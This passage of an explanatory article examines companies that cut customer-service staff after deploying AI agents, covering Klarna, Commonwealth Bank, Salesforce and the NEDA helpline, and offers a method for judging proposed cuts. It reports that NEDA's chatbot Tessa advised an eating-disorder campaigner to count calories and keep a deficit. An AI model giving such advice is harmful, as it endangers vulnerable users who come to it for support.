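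The forecast is also rather easy to fulfil. A company that dismissed 200 phone workers and took back three under a new title might count towards it. Gartner (2026) later predicted that by 2029 employers across all kinds of work will rehire 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. That forecast would be a better test of whether the cuts were mistakes, because it counts people instead of companies.

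Few of the staff cuts seem to have come after AI had proved successful. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the 275 leaders had got the return they expected from AI. Even if all of those leaders had cut staff, at least four in five of the organisations that made cuts had not got that return.

Employment figures also point to a modest decline. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the world had 5.3% fewer call-centre workers than at the peak in December 2023. The number has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and the most recent fall was the largest. The firm's quarterly data, which start in 2009, show no earlier year-on-year falls.

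The best reason to suspect that AI is reducing call-centre jobs comes from middle-income countries, where these jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of call-centre jobs stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing. A general downturn wouldn't explain this difference, but other changes in customer service, such as better apps, could.

In August, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that call-centre employment overseas was still growing fast. This doesn't necessarily contradict Revelio Labs, because the world total can shrink while some countries gain jobs. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000.

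### Klarna

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is a more complicated case than people usually suggest when they cite it as a firm that replaced its staff with AI and regretted it.

Klarna launched its agent in early 2024 and paused hiring for more than a year. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reports the company's announcement, after the first month, that the agent had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the agent as with people, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers got their answer in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

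At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, so 700 people would each have to work about 600 hours a month. Klarna must have assumed much less working time per chat, perhaps because staff handle several at once or because the 11 minutes included waiting.

Klarna expected the agent to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024, and in the filing for its share sale it reported a saving of almost that much, $39 million. The Information called the saving "pitifully small" for a company that had talked so much about AI.

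In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna had saved money on schedule and the first month's satisfaction figures had looked fine, so a company that judged the cut only by those two measures would have seen no reason to reconsider.

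At most, Klarna partly reversed course, although Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, treats the change as a reversal. Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in as Uber drivers do, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand people it employed through outsourcing firms. The new workers would therefore mostly take over from other people. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that Siemiatkowski clarified within two weeks that the company was not retreating from AI.

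Siemiatkowski also promised that there would "be always a human if you want". *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that 87% of people in another Gartner survey called this option essential, although half also found AI support easier. A month after his promise, Siemiatkowski described human help as a VIP service, TechCrunch reported in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025). If a company kept its staff mainly for its best customers, those staff would hear very little about what its agent was telling everyone else.

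Klarna now presents its cuts as a success, though an analyst at the research firm Forrester told CX Dive in November 2025 that the company had "overpivoted" on AI. In February 2026, Klarna announced that since late 2022 its headcount had fallen by 49% and its operating expenses by 8%, while revenue had grown by 104%. The headcount presumably leaves out the staff of outsourcing firms, so it doesn't measure how many people still answer Klarna's customers.

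### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer service workers that it no longer needed their jobs. It had introduced a voice bot to answer callers, and according to the Finance Sector Union, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The union disputed this and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. Its members said that calls were rising, that the bank was offering overtime, and that team leaders were answering phones. In August the bank reversed the decision. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank, or leave.

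The bank's case looks weak even on its own figure. Divided among 45 workers, 2,000 calls a week is 44 each, or about nine a day. If a call takes ten minutes and a worker spends 28 hours a week on calls, 2,000 calls are enough work for 12 people. The average call would have had to last 38 minutes to fill 45 jobs. The workers may have had other duties, but the voice bot wasn't doing those.

A weekly total is also the wrong evidence of the bot's effect, because calls to a bank rise and fall with interest rates, tax deadlines and faults in its app. To separate the bot's effect from these changes, the bank could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to a person, as before, and compared how many in each group ended up needing one.

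### Salesforce

Around the start of September 2025, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said in a podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because its agent was handling around half of customer conversations. That cut, about 44%, is much larger than the average in Gartner's survey.

The company gave a milder account, saying that the agent had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into other departments such as sales. Those moves leave most of the 4,000 jobs unexplained, but attrition could account for many of them. At the turnover typical of US contact centres, 44% of the staff would leave in 12 to 18 months, though well-paid engineers probably leave less often.

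CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs* also mentions Salesforce as a company that ties attrition to automation. It describes Salesforce and the broadcaster Sky, which cut 2,000 contact-centre jobs, as unusual. In the survey it covers, 85% of leaders were giving their staff wider responsibilities.

Salesforce hasn't announced a reversal. It sells the agent, so a large cut in its own support department is useful publicity, and outsiders have no independent measure of what happened to the quality of support. The support staff also analysed the agent's poor answers in its first year. A company can probably do this analysis with 5,000 people, but only if it still gives some of them the time.

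Salesforce advises its customers to be more cautious than it was. Its *How to Redesign Customer Service for Humans and AI* recommends starting with less than 5% of service volume and deciding which problems will stay with people, such as urgent or upsetting ones.

### The eating-disorders helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, ran a helpline with about six paid staff and 200 volunteers. In March 2023, days after the staff's union won recognition, NEDA told the staff it would close the helpline on June 1. It cited a growing number of callers in crisis, the legal risk of handling them, and long waits. The staff saw the closure as retaliation for forming the union.

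NEDA planned to promote a chatbot named Tessa, which university researchers had designed to take people through a short course on body image using prewritten replies. The helpline staff understood that Tessa would replace them. NEDA's leaders said it was never meant to, and in a sense they were right, because a body-image course can't do what a helpline does. But people who would have contacted the helpline were going to find Tessa instead.

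At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its replies. Tessa had recommended that she count calories, weigh herself regularly and keep a daily calorie deficit, which is dangerous advice for many of the people NEDA serves. NEDA took Tessa offline almost immediately.

Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a feature that could generate answers. Cass said its contract covered the change. NEDA said it had not been told about the change and would never have approved it. Either way, no one at NEDA had checked the new answers before people received them.

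NEDA also said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that it had not heard of anything like this. That is weak evidence that other users didn't get similar advice, because someone with an eating disorder may welcome advice on losing weight and would then have no reason to complain.

Closing the helpline didn't cause the bad advice, because the new feature was added before the decision to close, and the helpline was still open when Maxwell tried Tessa. The helpline staff didn't check Tessa's conversations either. But the closure meant that two days after NEDA rightly switched Tessa off, people who needed to talk to someone at NEDA could reach neither the chatbot nor the helpline. NEDA kept the helpline closed and pointed people to its website and other organisations.

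### What a company loses

Critics of staff cuts list many things that disappear with the jobs. The four cases support some of these much better than others.

| What the company loses | Evidence in the four cases | Shown or argued |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for a surge | Overtime and team leaders on the phones at Commonwealth Bank | Shown, if the union's account is right |
| Something to fall back on when the agent is off | NEDA had neither a helpline nor a chatbot | Shown |
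| People who hear complaints first | Commonwealth Bank's staff knew that calls were rising | Partly shown |
| Knowledge that nobody wrote down | None | Argued |
| Corrected examples for improving the agent | None | Argued |
| Junior jobs that train later reviewers | None | Argued |

Surge capacity and a fallback matter for oversight as well as service, because a company can only switch off a faulty agent if customers have somewhere else to go. The furniture shop's supervisor may have a pause button, but if pressing it leaves five workers to handle 139 customers an hour, the manager will want a very good reason first. Each staff cut therefore makes it more tempting to leave a faulty agent running.

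The evidence on complaints is indirect. The bank's workers learned that calls were rising by answering them, and their union passed this on. If they had already left, the bank might have taken longer to find out. But nobody has compared how quickly companies discover faults before and after cutting staff, and the people who answer phones can only report what callers tell them.

Unwritten knowledge is hard to study because companies don't know what they have until they need it. Suppose an experienced worker at the furniture shop knows that one courier never carries sofas upstairs, despite the promise on its website, and books another for customers in flats. No article mentions this. After the worker leaves, the agent books the first courier for those customers, and failed deliveries rise without an obvious cause. Kathy Ross of Gartner warns that companies that rehire must restore "knowledge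 and experience that may have been lost".

Staff also produce the examples that companies use to improve their agents. T-Tech, for instance, used its workers' corrections to teach its system when to hand over control. Fewer workers make fewer corrections, from a narrower range of cases. This loss may be shrinking, since Keeta now has another company's model write most such corrections, but someone still has to know whether they are right.

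The effects of cutting junior jobs take the longest to appear. If a contact centre stopped hiring and its experienced staff left at the industry's usual rate of 30 to 45% a year, only 17 to 34 of every 100 would remain after three years. This estimate is pessimistic, because long-serving staff tend to stay longer, but the centre would have trained nobody to replace those who left. It would have to hire its reviewers from companies that were still training people.

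That pool may be shrinking as well. Revelio Labs describes call centres as one of the most reliable routes into office work in poorer countries, but only 10.8% of workers who move on reach technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The data show fewer people starting out, but not yet a shortage of reviewers.

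Salesforce points out that the dull tasks an agent takes over can give workers a rest, and suggests shorter shifts, more breaks and higher wages for those who remain. All of these reduce the saving, and companies rarely include that cost in their plans.

### Cuts that have held

Companies do not always regret these cuts. Klarna has not gone back to its old staffing, and Salesforce has not reported returning to 9,000 support staff. In Gartner's summer survey, at least two-thirds of respondents who had cut staff because of AI had not rehired. That minimum assumes that everyone who had rehired was in this group.

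Revelio Labs' data also suggest that companies are not widely discovering that they cut too much. If they were, call-centre employment should have begun to recover by now, but the decline has deepened. The data might miss workers rehired under other job titles, but such rehiring would have to be on a large scale to change this conclusion.

The failures are also getting old. NEDA's chatbot dates from 2023, Klarna's complaint about quality from May 2025 and the Commonwealth Bank's mistake from that summer. Agents are much better now, and a company may be able to safely cut a job today that it couldn't then. But the bank misjudged how much work its staff had, and a better model wouldn't have prevented that.

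A cut that has held is one the company hasn't reversed, but it may still have done harm. Rehiring is expensive and embarrassing, so a company may accept slightly worse service for years. None of these companies has published the share of customers who got a wrong answer before and after the cut.

Many companies also save money without cutting staff. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 55% of leaders had kept their staffing stable while serving more customers. If the number of customers grows by 10% a year and the agent handles the extra customers, the company avoids hiring, keeps its experienced people and can still switch the agent off. This is much safer than cutting staff, but it only works for a company that is growing.

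### Judging a proposed cut

A manager who receives a proposal to cut staff should first list what those people do all week, because the software that counts chats won't record most of their other work.

Suppose the furniture shop has ten service workers who each work 40 hours a week. Each spends 30 hours on customers' questions and 10 on other things, such as training new colleagues, telling the editor about outdated articles and chasing couriers. The agent can take half of the questions, which frees 150 of the 400 hours, the equivalent of fewer than four jobs. If the shop cuts half the staff to match, the remaining five will be 50 hours short every week. They will probably drop the reports to the editor first, because no customer is waiting for them.

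For two weeks before any decision, the workers could also note every answer they gave that wasn't in the knowledge base. The shop would get a list of its unwritten knowledge while the people who have it are still there. (They may not be enthusiastic if they know why the manager is asking, which is a reason to do this routinely.)

The company then has to divide the list between the agent and people. For tasks that fixed rules and structured data can settle, Salesforce proposes that the company should have to prove software can't do the work before giving it to a person. Its examples include processing a return, which the furniture shop's agent got wrong. Ross reverses the burden of proof and wants cuts to follow "proven and sustained AI performance". Ross's rule is better for staff cuts, because they are slow to undo.

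The shop should test the agent with real customers before cutting any staff. It could send a random half of suitable questions to the agent and the rest to people, then compare repeat contacts, complaints and refunds. If about 10% of customers normally come back with the same problem, the shop needs around 3,800 conversations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12%. That is too few to measure rare, serious faults, so someone should also read the riskiest conversations in full.

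The shop can also test the cut before making it, by taking the workers whose jobs are at risk off the queue for a month, giving them other useful work and seeing whether the remaining staff can cope. At Commonwealth Bank, a week or two would probably have been enough to show that they couldn't. The test should include a busy period, because a team that can manage in a quiet month may still be too small for a busy one.

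Review needs its own budget, which the company shouldn't cut when escalations fall. As fewer conversations escalate, the company needs more review just as it is looking for things to cut. If the example company reduced its escalations from 20% to 10%, it would save about 1,670 hours a month. Using just a tenth of that time for review would increase the reviewers' hours by 70%. The reviewers should also report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings.

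As with a rollback of the agent, the manager should write down beforehand which results would lead them to reverse the cuts. The thresholds here are only examples.

| Result | When to bring people back |
|---|---|
| Average wait for a person | Over five minutes for two weeks running |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | Two points higher than among customers whom people served |
| Wrong refusals in a random sample of refund conversations | Twice the rate before the cut |
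| Time from a reported fault to its repair | More than a week on average |
| Resignations among the remaining staff | A third above normal |

The comparison of repeat contacts works only if people still handle some of the questions that the agent could answer. The company could permanently send a random 5% of those questions to its staff. In the example, that is 4,000 conversations a month, enough work to keep about five of the 87 jobs that the agent could replace. The company would get a fair comparison every month and a source of good answers, and new staff could learn the ordinary work by handling these conversations. Few finance departments will like this, but it would cost about 6% of the saving.

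The thresholds also depend on how fast the company can rehire. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision in weeks because it could still offer the 45 people their jobs. A company that needs three months to recruit and train replacements will have the problem for that long, so it should set its thresholds lower and act on them sooner. Cutting through attrition makes a reversal easier, since the company only has to start hiring again. But the company doesn't choose who leaves, and the first to go may be the worker who knows about the courier.
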